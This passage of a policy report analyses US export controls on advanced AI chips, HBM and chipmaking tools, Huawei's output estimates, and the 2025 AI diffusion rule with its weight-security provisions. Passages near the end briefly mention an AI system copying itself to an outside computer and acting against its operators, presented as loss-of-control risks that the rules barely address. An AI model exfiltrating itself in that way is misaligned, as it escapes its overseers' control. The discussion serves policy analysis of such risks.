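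BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing for chips in the 3A090.b bands. The seller needed a written purchase order and had to tell BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then had 25 days to decide whether to object. If none objected, the seller could ship without a licence. The exception did not cover sales to military users or to anyone for whom the Entity List required a licence.

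Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt from 3A090 if their TPP was below 4,800. Above that, a gaming chip could use the notification procedure, while a data-centre chip with the same score needed a licence. A chip's marketing could therefore affect its legal treatment, even though the chip performs the same calculations wherever it is used.

### How the H20 fitted under the limits

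The H100 does about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second on a die of 814 square millimetres. Its scores are

$$\text{TPP} = 989 \times 16 = 15{,}824, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{15{,}824}{814} \approx 19.4.$$

It is more than three times over both limits in 3A090.a.

For the H20, its next chip for China, Nvidia had to cut the processor itself. The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It is generally understood to use the same die as the H100 with much of the circuitry switched off. Switched-off silicon still counts towards the area, so its scores are

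$$\text{TPP} = 148 \times 16 = 2{,}368, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{2{,}368}{814} \approx 2.9.$$

Now go through the bands. The H20 is below 4,800, which rules out 3A090.a.1, and its density is below 5.92, which rules out 3A090.a.2. It misses 3A090.b.1 because its TPP is below 2,400, and 3A090.b.2 because its density is below 3.2. Under the October 2023 thresholds, Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence or even a notification. (The government imposed a separate licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025.)

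Nvidia could hardly have given the H20 more processing speed while keeping it outside the bands. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more avoids them only if its density is below 1.6, which would take over 1,500 square millimetres of modern silicon, nearly twice the area of the largest single die. The practical ceiling for a single-die chip was therefore just under 2,400, and the H20 reached almost 99 per cent of it.

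| Nvidia chip | TPP | Density | NVLink, GB per second | Memory speed, TB per second | 3A090 licence for China, 2022 | 3A090 licence for China, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | No | No |

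(The figures are Nvidia's specifications and the arithmetic above. The 2022 column applies the earlier test to the H20, which came out later.)

Nvidia restored the full 900 gigabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth in the H20, since BIS no longer tested for interconnect speed. The H20's memory is also faster and larger than the H100's, with 96 gigabytes versus 80. Neither TPP nor performance density measures memory speed or capacity.

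Fast memory matters most when a company runs a finished model. If a model has 70 billion weights stored at one byte each, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes to produce the next word for a single user. The H100 can do that about 48 times a second and the H20 about 57 times, so the H20 is nearly 20 per cent faster at this task even though it is a much weaker chip.

The H20's advantage disappears when many people use the chip at once. One reading of the weights can serve a batch of users, but each user adds calculation. At about 44 users, the H20's processor becomes the bottleneck and the two chips produce text at the same rate. With several hundred users, the H100 produces between six and seven times as much text. These idealised figures leave out the record of each conversation, which the chip also has to read from memory and which helps the H20 when conversations are long.

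### Buyers in other countries

In 2022 the chip thresholds applied to shipments to China. BIS came to believe that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad, and that dealers were diverting chips through third countries. The 2023 revision therefore extended the licence requirement to countries that raise national security or missile technology concerns and countries under a US arms embargo, except for members of certain groups of US partners.

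As with Saudi Arabia, license applications for most of the added countries faced a presumption of approval. The license requirement let BIS review a sale before the chips shipped. Sales of less powerful chips in the 3A090.b bands to countries not under an arms embargo didn't require notifying BIS.

The revision also required a licence for sales outside the new country groups if the seller knew that the buyer, or the buyer's ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Germany was outside the groups, so a German company could buy H100s for a data centre in Frankfurt without a licence, but a Chinese cloud company could not. BIS explained that Chinese companies could otherwise set up servers abroad and continue training their models there.

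The regulations still did not cover renting, so until the remote-access rule of November 2026 a German or American cloud company could rent H100s to a Chinese customer. BIS had noticed this and asked cloud providers for comments, including on whether they should have to check who their customers were.

### What a limit on single chips leaves open

An exporter can work out a chip's total processing performance (TPP) from its data sheet, and a customs officer can look up its model number. Such simple checks are a great advantage in a rule that thousands of companies have to follow. But no single chip is dangerous. A developer's capabilities depend on how many chips it has, how long it runs them and what it runs on them, and the data sheet shows none of these.

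The training run in the first section needed 30,000 H100s for a little over three months. An H100 has 6.7 times the raw arithmetic speed of an H20, so the same run would need about 200,000 H20s. The chips and electricity would be very expensive, and keeping so many chips working together is hard. The thresholds made large training runs much more expensive for China, which may well have been worth doing, but they didn't limit the number of chips a company could buy. BIS knew that a buyer could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. It wrote that the chips in 3A090.b could train large AI systems if they belonged to "a sufficiently well-resourced actor".

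The supercomputer definition came closest to limiting total compute, but it fits AI poorly because it counts 64-bit and 32-bit operations, while AI developers do most of their work at 16 bits or fewer. It also counts only the computing power in one hall, and a company can own several.

Under the 2022 test, Chinese developers could still buy chips suitable for both training and running AI models. Training on A800s or H800s involved a modest loss of efficiency. The loss was even smaller when running a finished model, because a model that fits on one chip, or on the few chips in one server, makes little use of fast links between chips. The 2023 test made training much harder but left running models largely unrestricted, since it allowed the H20, which was well suited to running them.

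This was a sensible choice if the main danger was that China would train a more powerful model than anyone else had. It does less about the dangers of running many copies of an existing model, for instance to search for weaknesses in thousands of computer networks at once. Training and running models have also become less distinct since 2023. Developers now train "reasoning" models partly by having them attempt the same problems repeatedly and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Producing those attempts is the same kind of work as answering users, so a chip that is good at running models also helps to improve them.

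Neither rule controlled model weights. Some accounts say otherwise, perhaps because both rules restrict "software" and "technology" along with chips. In the entries for advanced chips, these words refer to what is needed to develop or produce the chips, not to language models trained on them. In July 2023, between the two rules, Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 models for anyone to download. A Chinese company could run them on H20s without permission from BIS.

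## The December 2024 limits on memory and chipmaking equipment

Limits on Nvidia's sales do not restrict the chips China makes for itself. BIS had restricted some chipmaking tools since 2022, but Chinese factories kept buying foreign machines that the rules missed, and Huawei was building its own Ascend AI chips largely from imported parts. On 2 December 2024, BIS extended its controls to such machines and parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gives two main objectives, which are to slow China's development of AI that might change warfare and to impair its attempt to build its own chip industry.

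As in 2023, BIS also described dangers from the AI models themselves. It wrote that large models could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, and it worried about tools with "increasingly autonomous capabilities".

### The memory limit

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips joined by thousands of tiny vertical wires. For the December rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security defined a new measure:

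$$\text{memory bandwidth density} = \frac{\text{bandwidth in GB per second}}{\text{area of the stack in mm}^2}.$$

A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs a licence for China if its bandwidth density is more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A good stack in 2020 moved roughly 460 gigabytes a second and covered roughly 110 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 4.2. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production was over the threshold, so in practice the limit applied to all HBM. As with processors, using density meant that a manufacturer couldn't avoid the limit by dividing a stack into smaller ones.

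Companies headquartered in China face a presumption of denial, while foreign companies' plants in China get a presumption of approval. American and allied companies can also send stacks that score below 3.3 to trusted packaging sites without a licence, if they track the memory they send and get back.

The limit covers only HBM sold on its own. Once a manufacturer has mounted the memory beside a processor, only the rules for the processor apply. Nvidia could therefore keep selling China the H20, which carries more HBM than an H100, until the government restricted these sales four months later. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that some suppliers also used the exemption to ship HBM to China attached to chips that didn't work, presumably so that the buyer could remove the memory.

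(Patel and colleagues write for SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm that follows the chip supply chain closely. They want tighter controls.)

The delay before the memory limit took effect was a bigger loophole. BIS announced the limit on 2 December but gave exporters until 31 December to comply, and the press had been predicting it for months. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China seven million stacks between those two dates, out of 13 million that China obtained from all foreign suppliers. They estimate that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, or about eight stacks per chip. At that rate, Samsung's seven million stacks are enough for about 875,000 chips.

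### Machines that contain a single chip

BIS also added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. The machines print patterns on silicon wafers, etch, clean and heat them, lay down thin films, implant ions and inspect the results. Some of the software can make an older machine do the work of a newer one.

BIS wrote two new foreign direct product rules to reach machines made by foreign companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The first rule covers certain advanced machines going to China, whoever the buyer is. The second covers a longer list of machines, but only when the deal involves an organisation that BIS has tagged "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. The tag initially applied to 16 organisations, nine new to the list and seven already on it, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor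 Manufacturing Items* (2024).

Both rules can apply to a foreign-made machine if it contains even one chip made with American tools, and BIS tells exporters to presume that any chip was made that way. Since every modern machine contains a chip, the rules cover nearly every machine of the listed types anywhere in the world.

Then BIS exempted exporters in a group of friendly countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, because their governments could impose their own controls. This avoided a dispute with the two most important foreign suppliers, but it made the policy depend on those countries quickly adopting matching controls. Patel and colleagues complain that such controls often arrive six months late or never, and that Chinese factories use the delay to order years' worth of equipment. They add that some older ASML machines, which China could still buy in 2025, can make 7-nanometre-class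 chips, the technology used in Huawei's Ascends.

BIS also revised its definition of advanced DRAM, because a factory could pack memory more densely by redesigning or stacking the cells without triggering the 2022 rule's 18-nanometre limit. From December 2024, DRAM counted as advanced if a single memory cell was smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if the chip or stack held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS warned exporters about factories that claim to make only older chips but are physically connected to a building where advanced production takes place. An exporter should treat the two buildings as one unless it can show otherwise.

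The 140 additions to the Entity List included chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies, but not CXMT, China's main DRAM maker and the company most likely to produce HBM. CXMT had expected to be listed and stockpiled tools in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, but it was still not on the list in September 2025. It could also buy equipment from Japan to form the vertical wires in an HBM stack. BIS had cut off China's supply of foreign memory but left CXMT considerable room to grow as a domestic replacement.

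### How TSMC came to make Huawei's chips

American rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. In late 2024 the research firm TechInsights found that TSMC had nonetheless made the processor die in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered a chip closely resembling Huawei's. Sophgo denied any link with Huawei.

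Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes a CSIS report in which government officials said that TSMC had made more than two million 910B dies for Huawei's shell companies. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. Each 910C chip uses two dies, so 2.9 million dies would be enough for 1.45 million chips if none failed in assembly.

The world's most sophisticated chipmaker could miss this because a foundry, which makes chips that other companies design, sees the pattern it has to print but may have little idea how fast the finished product will run. Its contract may forbid it to study the design, and another company may do the packaging. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS later conceded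 that a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits, so the test was unlikely to catch a designer who lied about such a chip.

The foundry rule of January 2025 turned the burden round. A foundry must now presume that any processor made at about 16 nanometres or below is over the limits and needs a licence, wherever it is going, unless one of these conditions holds:

- A trusted designer declares that the chip is below the limits. BIS named 33 approved designers, among them Nvidia, Apple and Google's parent company. Other designers from Taiwan and partner countries could qualify for a time by giving the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
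- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and confirms that it has few enough transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the number of transistors.

The ceiling is 30 billion transistors, and for chips without HBM it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*). This seems an improvement, because foundries and packagers can count transistors much more easily than they can detect a false claim about a chip's speed. BIS announced 16 more Entity List additions with the rule, including Sophgo, but the dies were already in China by then (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence*, 2025).

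### How many AI chips Huawei can make

Huawei needs dies and memory in fixed proportions, so the scarcer of the two decides its output:

$$\text{910Cs} = \min\left(\frac{\text{working dies}}{2},\ \frac{\text{HBM stacks}}{8}\right).$$

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC, China's leading foundry, to have enough capacity in 2026 for more than five million of Huawei's 910C chips. They expected CXMT to make about two million stacks of HBM, enough for only 250,000 chips at eight stacks each. On those estimates, more HBM would raise Huawei's output, but a new chip factory would not. Huawei could use slower kinds of memory, but Patel and colleagues consider them unsuitable for training and serving the leading models.

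Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 vary fourfold. The Commerce Department gave the lowest, telling Congress in June that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reports that figure without saying how the department reached it. He also cites people familiar with Huawei's plans, who expected 300,000 to 400,000. His middle scenario uses 400,000, and his high scenario doubles that to 800,000 to test whether Huawei could then catch up with Nvidia.

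Patel and colleagues based their estimate on how many wafers SMIC can process, what share of the dies work, how many dies came from TSMC and how much memory was available. They estimated 805,000 chips for 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. They forecast that the total would fall to between 250,000 and 300,000 in 2026, once the foreign memory ran out.

In the newest forecast, the Wall Street Journal's sources expect Huawei to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Chinese-language news report. About half would be the new Ascend 950.

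The table converts these chips to H100 equivalents using a finding by DeepSeek researchers, cited by McGuire, that the 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100. The 910B has one die instead of two, so 30 per cent is a fair guess for it. Where the mix of chips is unknown, the table uses 60 per cent for all of them, which is probably too high because the 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C.

| Estimate | 2025, chips | 2025, in H100s | 2026, chips | 2026, in H100s |
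|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 200,000 | up to 120,000 | none | none |
| McGuire, middle scenario | 400,000 | 240,000 | 1 million | up to 600,000 |
| McGuire, high scenario | 800,000 | 480,000 | 2 million | up to 1.2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | about 440,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 | 150,000 to 180,000 |
| Wall Street Journal's sources | about 750,000 | up to 450,000 | 1.5 million | up to 900,000 |

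(The Commerce figure is for China as a whole, and the others are for Huawei. Cambricon and other Chinese designers also make AI chips, but these sources give no totals for them.)

Part of the disagreement is probably about what to count. Patel and colleagues include chips with TSMC dies, and they think Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without them. An official asked how many chips China can produce might reasonably leave those chips out. There is also some confusion. McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but SemiAnalysis's September 2025 article forecasts about that many for 2026.

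Interests may also matter, since a low number helps both the Commerce Department and McGuire. The department was describing the results of its own policy. McGuire served on the National Security Council when it was designing the controls, and he was arguing against the sale of Nvidia's H200 to China.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says that the company's share of the Chinese market for AI chips has dropped to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The claim suggests that the controls have made Nvidia's customers switch to Huawei, an impression that helps Nvidia because it wants to sell more in China. But market share doesn't measure the size of the market. Huawei can dominate Chinese sales while leaving many buyers without chips, and it is expected to fall short of demand in 2026. 聯合新聞網 reports that Chinese regulators have also privately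 told companies to stop buying from Nvidia, so American rules can't be the whole reason Nvidia's share fell.

The hardest figure to explain is the 1.5 million chips Huawei may ship in 2026, about five times what Patel and colleagues forecast. One possible explanation is leftover memory. If a 910B uses four stacks, the chips they count for 2024 and 2025 needed about eight million stacks, which leaves five million of the 13 million unaccounted for. Other companies may have used those, or Huawei may have wasted them in production, but if they were stockpiled, they would be enough for over 600,000 more 910Cs. Smuggled memory or faster progress inside China could also explain the figure, or the 1.5 million may be a target that Huawei will miss.

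Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. McGuire assumes that Nvidia makes 6.75 million much better chips in 2026, and calculates that even two million from Huawei would supply only 4 per cent as much computing power. But the middle of the 2025 range is already several times the 30,000 H100s in the training run described in the first section. The limits on memory and machines have held back China's production, but it is still large enough for a developer to train a dangerous model.

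### Did the controls create China's chip industry?

Critics say that the controls have helped China. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* makes the strongest version of this claim, that they have "supercharged" China's decades-long quest for self-sufficiency. If so, the United States has delayed China by a few years but lost the leverage that export controls gave it.

China was certainly trying to build its own chip industry before the October 2022 controls. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan, and a second in 2019, with about 204 billion. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set targets for supplying its own chips, and CXMT was founded in 2016. In July 2022, three months before the controls, TechInsights reported that SMIC was already making 7-nanometre chips. The controls therefore can't have created the industry, although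 the earlier American measures against Huawei may well have sped up its development.

Much of China's effort to build a domestic chip industry sped up after the US controls. Its third national chip fund, set up in 2024, had about 344 billion yuan, roughly as much as the first two combined. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from effectively nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to Patel and colleagues. BIS itself wrote in December 2024 that China was responding to the restrictions by building more factories and funding domestic toolmakers. Demand also shifted toward domestic chips. Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice-premier, reportedly warned large AI companies that anyone who refused to use them was a traitor.

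Critics of the controls are probably right that Huawei would not have started building chip factories if it could have kept ordering from TSMC. But they tend to confuse China's effort to make chips with its actual output. When Huawei could get foreign parts, it took millions of dies from Taiwan and millions of memory stacks from South Korea, which suggests that its suppliers in China were inadequate. The controls gave China a much stronger reason to make its own chips but also made it harder to do so. So far the second effect looks larger for AI chips, but that may change because investment in factories and engineers brings benefits for years.

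Extreme-ultraviolet lithography is the hardest chipmaking technology for China to obtain. Without it, SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Analysts cited by the Wall Street Journal think China needs at least ten years to match today's machines, and the most pessimistic say fifty. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors that Chinese AI chips were only two years behind and that the real problem was making enough of them, which he expected to ease considerably in about five years. Both views could be right, since Chinese factories can make many more 7-nanometre chips without reaching the frontier. They plan to raise production of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030.

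China may be able to make its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sooner. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet producing HBM in volume in November 2026, though CXMT had reportedly begun trial production of a recent generation. Huawei was by then shipping memory under its own name but hadn't said who made it.

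## The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 and its withdrawal

By the end of 2024, BIS had restricted the chips China could buy and many of the parts and machines it needed to make its own. Companies in much of the rest of the world could still buy AI chips freely, and smugglers were moving some of those chips to China. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released the AI diffusion rule, which came closer than any other chip rule to a policy on dangerous AI. It would have governed where in the world anyone could build a large cluster of advanced chips and where developers could keep the weights of their most capable models.

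### Three groups of countries

BIS required a licence to export the most advanced data-centre chips to any country, but relaxed the requirement depending on the buyer's country. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a briefing by the law firm Perkins Coie, calls the resulting groups tiers.

The first tier was the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in these countries could receive chips in any of them without a licence if they signed a certificate promising not to pass the chips on. The third tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Licence applications for their companies faced a presumption of denial wherever the companies operated. All other countries were in the second tier, including Israel, Singapore, India, the Gulf states and 17 of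 the 27 European Union members, among them Poland.

Each second-tier country had a cap of 790 million TPP. Using the H100's score of 15,824, that is

$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824} \approx 49{,}900 \text{ H100s}.$$

The cap, which was the same for India as for Malta, applied to the total that BIS licensed for each country from 2025 to the end of 2027. BIS would presume approval up to the cap and refuse applications beyond it. A government could double its cap by giving the United States assurances.

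Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked* reported that an earlier draft set a cap of 507 million in 2025, rising to 1.02 billion by 2027, which would have started lower and ended higher than the cap in the final rule.

One of the two ways to buy chips outside the cap was a licence exception for small orders, which allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s. BIS counted a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer, so a firm couldn't multiply its allowance by setting up new subsidiaries. But only licensed chips counted towards the cap, so thirty unrelated buyers using their full allowances could have brought 51,000 H100s into a country in a single year.

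The other was to become a "validated end user", a company that BIS had approved to equip its data centres without a licence for each shipment. A company from the first tier could seek a universal approval, which covered data centres anywhere outside the third tier. With this approval, it could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside first-tier countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one second-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs at home. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore put at most 70,000 of them in the United Arab Emirates.

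Companies from the second tier could seek a national approval. Each approval covered one country and had its own ceiling, which rose in steps until 2027. The table converts these allowances into H100s and shows how long each number of chips would take to complete the training run of $10^{26}$ operations described in the first section, at the same 40 per cent efficiency.

| Allowance | TPP | H100s | Time for the training run |
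|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, one buyer, one year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 58 days |
| Country cap with assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 29 days |
| National approval, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 72 days |
| National approval, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 9 days |

By 2027, a single approved company could have held more than six times as much computing power in a country as the cap allowed all unapproved buyers there combined. BIS confirmed in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that chips sent to approved companies would not count against the country's cap. So the cap would not really have limited a country's total computing power. Its main effect would have been to push anyone with large plans to apply for approval, which came with conditions.

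### Guards, walls and output limits

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the rule's provisions, sets out those conditions. An approved data centre had to match FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that handle its unclassified data, and have an outside assessor confirm this every year. Its core server areas could have no windows, and it needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. The company had to screen staff for past work with the Chinese state, stop depending on Chinese AI chips, and report twice a year how many controlled chips it had and where they were.

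Applicants for national approval also had to explain how they would prove that the chips had stayed in the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the data centre and secure servers nearby. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply shows that the machine can't be far away.

For model weights, BIS added a limit on how fast data could leave. Companies had to monitor every connection through which someone might reach the weights. If a thief could copy them out through a connection in six months or less, that connection had to be a narrow one, built for a purpose such as answering users' questions. For a model of a trillion weights stored at one byte each, the six-month line falls at

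$$\frac{10^{12} \text{ bytes}}{1.58 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}} \approx 63{,}000 \text{ bytes per second},$$

which is slower than almost any home internet connection. A popular chatbot sends out more than that in ordinary text, so in practice the protection would have come from making sure the connection could carry answers and nothing else.

The rule also limited what approved companies could do with the chips. If a model was covered by the new weight control, they needed permission from BIS to train it in a second-tier country, such as the United Arab Emirates, or to rent out chips for a second-tier company to train it. They could fine-tune such a model in a second-tier country, using up to 25 per cent of the computation used to train the original, and could run it for customers freely.

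BIS aimed these precautions at spies, thieves and rival states. Some of them would also have made it harder for an AI system to copy itself to an outside computer, which is one way people imagine losing control of an AI.

### The first control on model weights

BIS created a new code, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The largest training runs of the time were about this size, so at first the control would have covered few models, if any.

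Developers needed a licence to send such weights to any other country. An exception let companies based in first-tier countries keep them in sufficiently secure facilities anywhere outside the third tier. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) reports a presumption of denial for every application, but the provisions in AGORA apply that presumption only to recipients from outside the first tier.

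The control also applied to foreign developers. As Trade Compliance Resource Hub explains, many of them train their models on chips made with American technology, and BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule to cover those models. In effect, the rule treated a data centre as a factory and the model as its product. A French company that trained a large closed model in France on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence or exception to send the weights abroad.

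The threshold could also rise. BIS exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks, presumably because there is little point in restricting what anyone can download. If $C$ is the number of operations used to train a closed model, and $C_{\text{open}}$ the number needed to match the best open one, then BIS controlled the weights only if

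$$C > \max\left(10^{26},\ C_{\text{open}}\right).$$

If a developer had published a model that would take $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations to match, a closed model trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ would have become free of the control, although nothing about it had changed. This makes sense for a rule meant to protect an American advantage, since the advantage would have gone. But the developer most willing to publish, which might well have been Chinese, would also have set the level of protection for everyone.

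Open-weight models were exempt, whatever their size. The export regulations generally don't cover published information, and a licence can't keep weights from one country once anyone can download them. Closed models had also historically been more advanced than open ones, according to King & Spalding, another law firm.

The exemption, though, left a gap in the rule's safeguards against misuse. A developer could publish its weights to the whole world without a licence, even if it needed one to send them to a single company in Warsaw. Publication is the more dangerous of the two if the concern is engineered pathogens. BIS stated expressly that its conditions on data centres did not prevent intentional publication.

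### The dangers BIS described

The Bureau of Industry and Security began its published reasons for the rule by citing an assessment from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies. According to the assessment, more capable models might enable advanced military and intelligence uses, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks, and assist human rights violations such as mass surveillance.

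In its most specific passage, BIS wrote that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could supply protocols and help with troubleshooting, so that people without training could design and make chemical or biological weapons cheaply. It also cited a Department of Homeland Security finding that this help could reach "both state and non-state actors".

The mention of non-state actors is a change from 2022, when BIS presented the danger almost entirely as something the Chinese state might do. A terrorist group with a stolen model is dangerous no matter which country trained the model, so this is a reason to guard American models as well as to keep chips from China. The security conditions suit the goal of guarding models well.

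BIS did not include loss of control in this account of the risks. It mentioned AI agents that interact with digital and physical systems, but described them as increasing what ordinary people can do, for example in writing code or using scientific tools. The provisions on licences, data centres and security also do not refer to a system that acts against its operators' wishes. BIS had come closer to the subject the month before, when it referred to tools with "increasingly autonomous capabilities".

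BIS regulated where developers could train the largest models and how they had to secure them, but it did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities or to stop training one that had them. The rule also did not limit what an American company could build in the United States. It should therefore appeal most to someone who thinks the main danger is that the wrong people will get hold of a powerful model. It did less to address danger from the model itself, though it would have improved security and perhaps reduced the number of training sites to monitor.

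### Who should decide where the clusters go?

The rule's supporters valued the leverage it gave the US government, which can attach terms to American chips if nearly everyone wants them. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes one aim as keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. Gregory Allen of CSIS defended the rule in *Time* in January 2025. He thought the competition with China had reached a critical moment and that it was very important for the United States to reach AGI first.

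The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research group that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like present methods. MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* discusses how export controls bear on catastrophic risk and on a coordinated pause in dangerous AI development. Governments that agreed to a pause would have to know where the large clusters were, and the rule's twice-yearly chip reports would have given Washington many of their locations. MIRI could therefore want many of the same measures as Allen, even though he wanted to win the AI race and MIRI wanted to be able to stop it.

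MIRI also raised the problem that algorithmic progress poses for any fixed threshold. If the computation needed for a given result halved each year, then after three years developers could match a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations using only $1.25 \times 10^{25}$, an eighth of the threshold. Over time, the control would have missed more and more models with the abilities it was written to cover.

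Nvidia led the opposition. Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, accused the administration of "attempting to rig market outcomes", and the company argued that the restrictions would hand market share to China. Allen agreed that some buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers, but told Time that they would find little to buy. Even with huge investment, a chipmaker needs five to ten years to produce advanced chips, and China couldn't get the equipment.

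Huawei's output since then mostly supports Allen. Even the highest forecast for 2026 falls short of demand inside China, which would leave few chips to export to countries such as Saudi Arabia or Malaysia. But his reply depends on AGI arriving soon. If it is fifteen years away, China has time to build the factories, and countries that the United States once put in the second tier may remember that when they choose a supplier.

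Finkle's point about the market was reasonable, even though Nvidia wanted to sell more chips. BIS proposed to limit, until 2027, how much computing power unapproved buyers could import in well over a hundred countries. It said the three-year schedule would give companies predictability while limiting the spread of the largest clusters. Officials in Washington have no good way of knowing how many chips India should have, and giving it the same cap as Malta suggests that they made little effort to work it out. The small-order exception would have spared universities and ordinary firms most of the paperwork, but it would also have allowed the leak described above.

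The tiers also offended allies without clearly improving security. They split the European Union's single market and put Poland, a NATO ally, in the same tier as Pakistan.

### Bargains in the Gulf

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, although Allen had thought the Trump administration would probably find the policy appealing. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with other countries. It promised a simpler replacement.

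That same day, as President Trump began a tour of the Gulf in Riyadh, Nvidia announced it would sell 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, as a first instalment. Two days later the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a vast data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, about a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

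Most of the 500,000 chips a year would have gone to companies that could have sought approval under the old rule, so G42's share is a fairer test than comparing the full total with the cap of 49,900 H100s. Nvidia's B200, a leading chip of 2025, scores about 36,000 TPP, so G42's 100,000 chips a year would come to 3.6 billion TPP. A national approval would have allowed G42 1.58 billion TPP by the end of 2025 and 5.06 billion in 2027. G42 would have passed the final ceiling in its second year.

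The larger change was in how the two sides set the number of chips. The diffusion rule had stated every second-tier country's cap and the conditions for exceeding it. Without the rule, each government negotiated its own terms, and the United States could ask for things unrelated to security. The Emirates, for instance, agreed to finance American data centres at least as large as their own. The administration still had the leverage that the rule's supporters valued, but it was using some of it to obtain investment.

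The chips also arrived more slowly than the announcements implied. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to receive up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements.

### Eighteen months as a rule on paper

The diffusion rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations because a press release can't repeal a regulation, and its legal effect was unclear. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* pointed out that BIS had not specifically addressed the control on model weights. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

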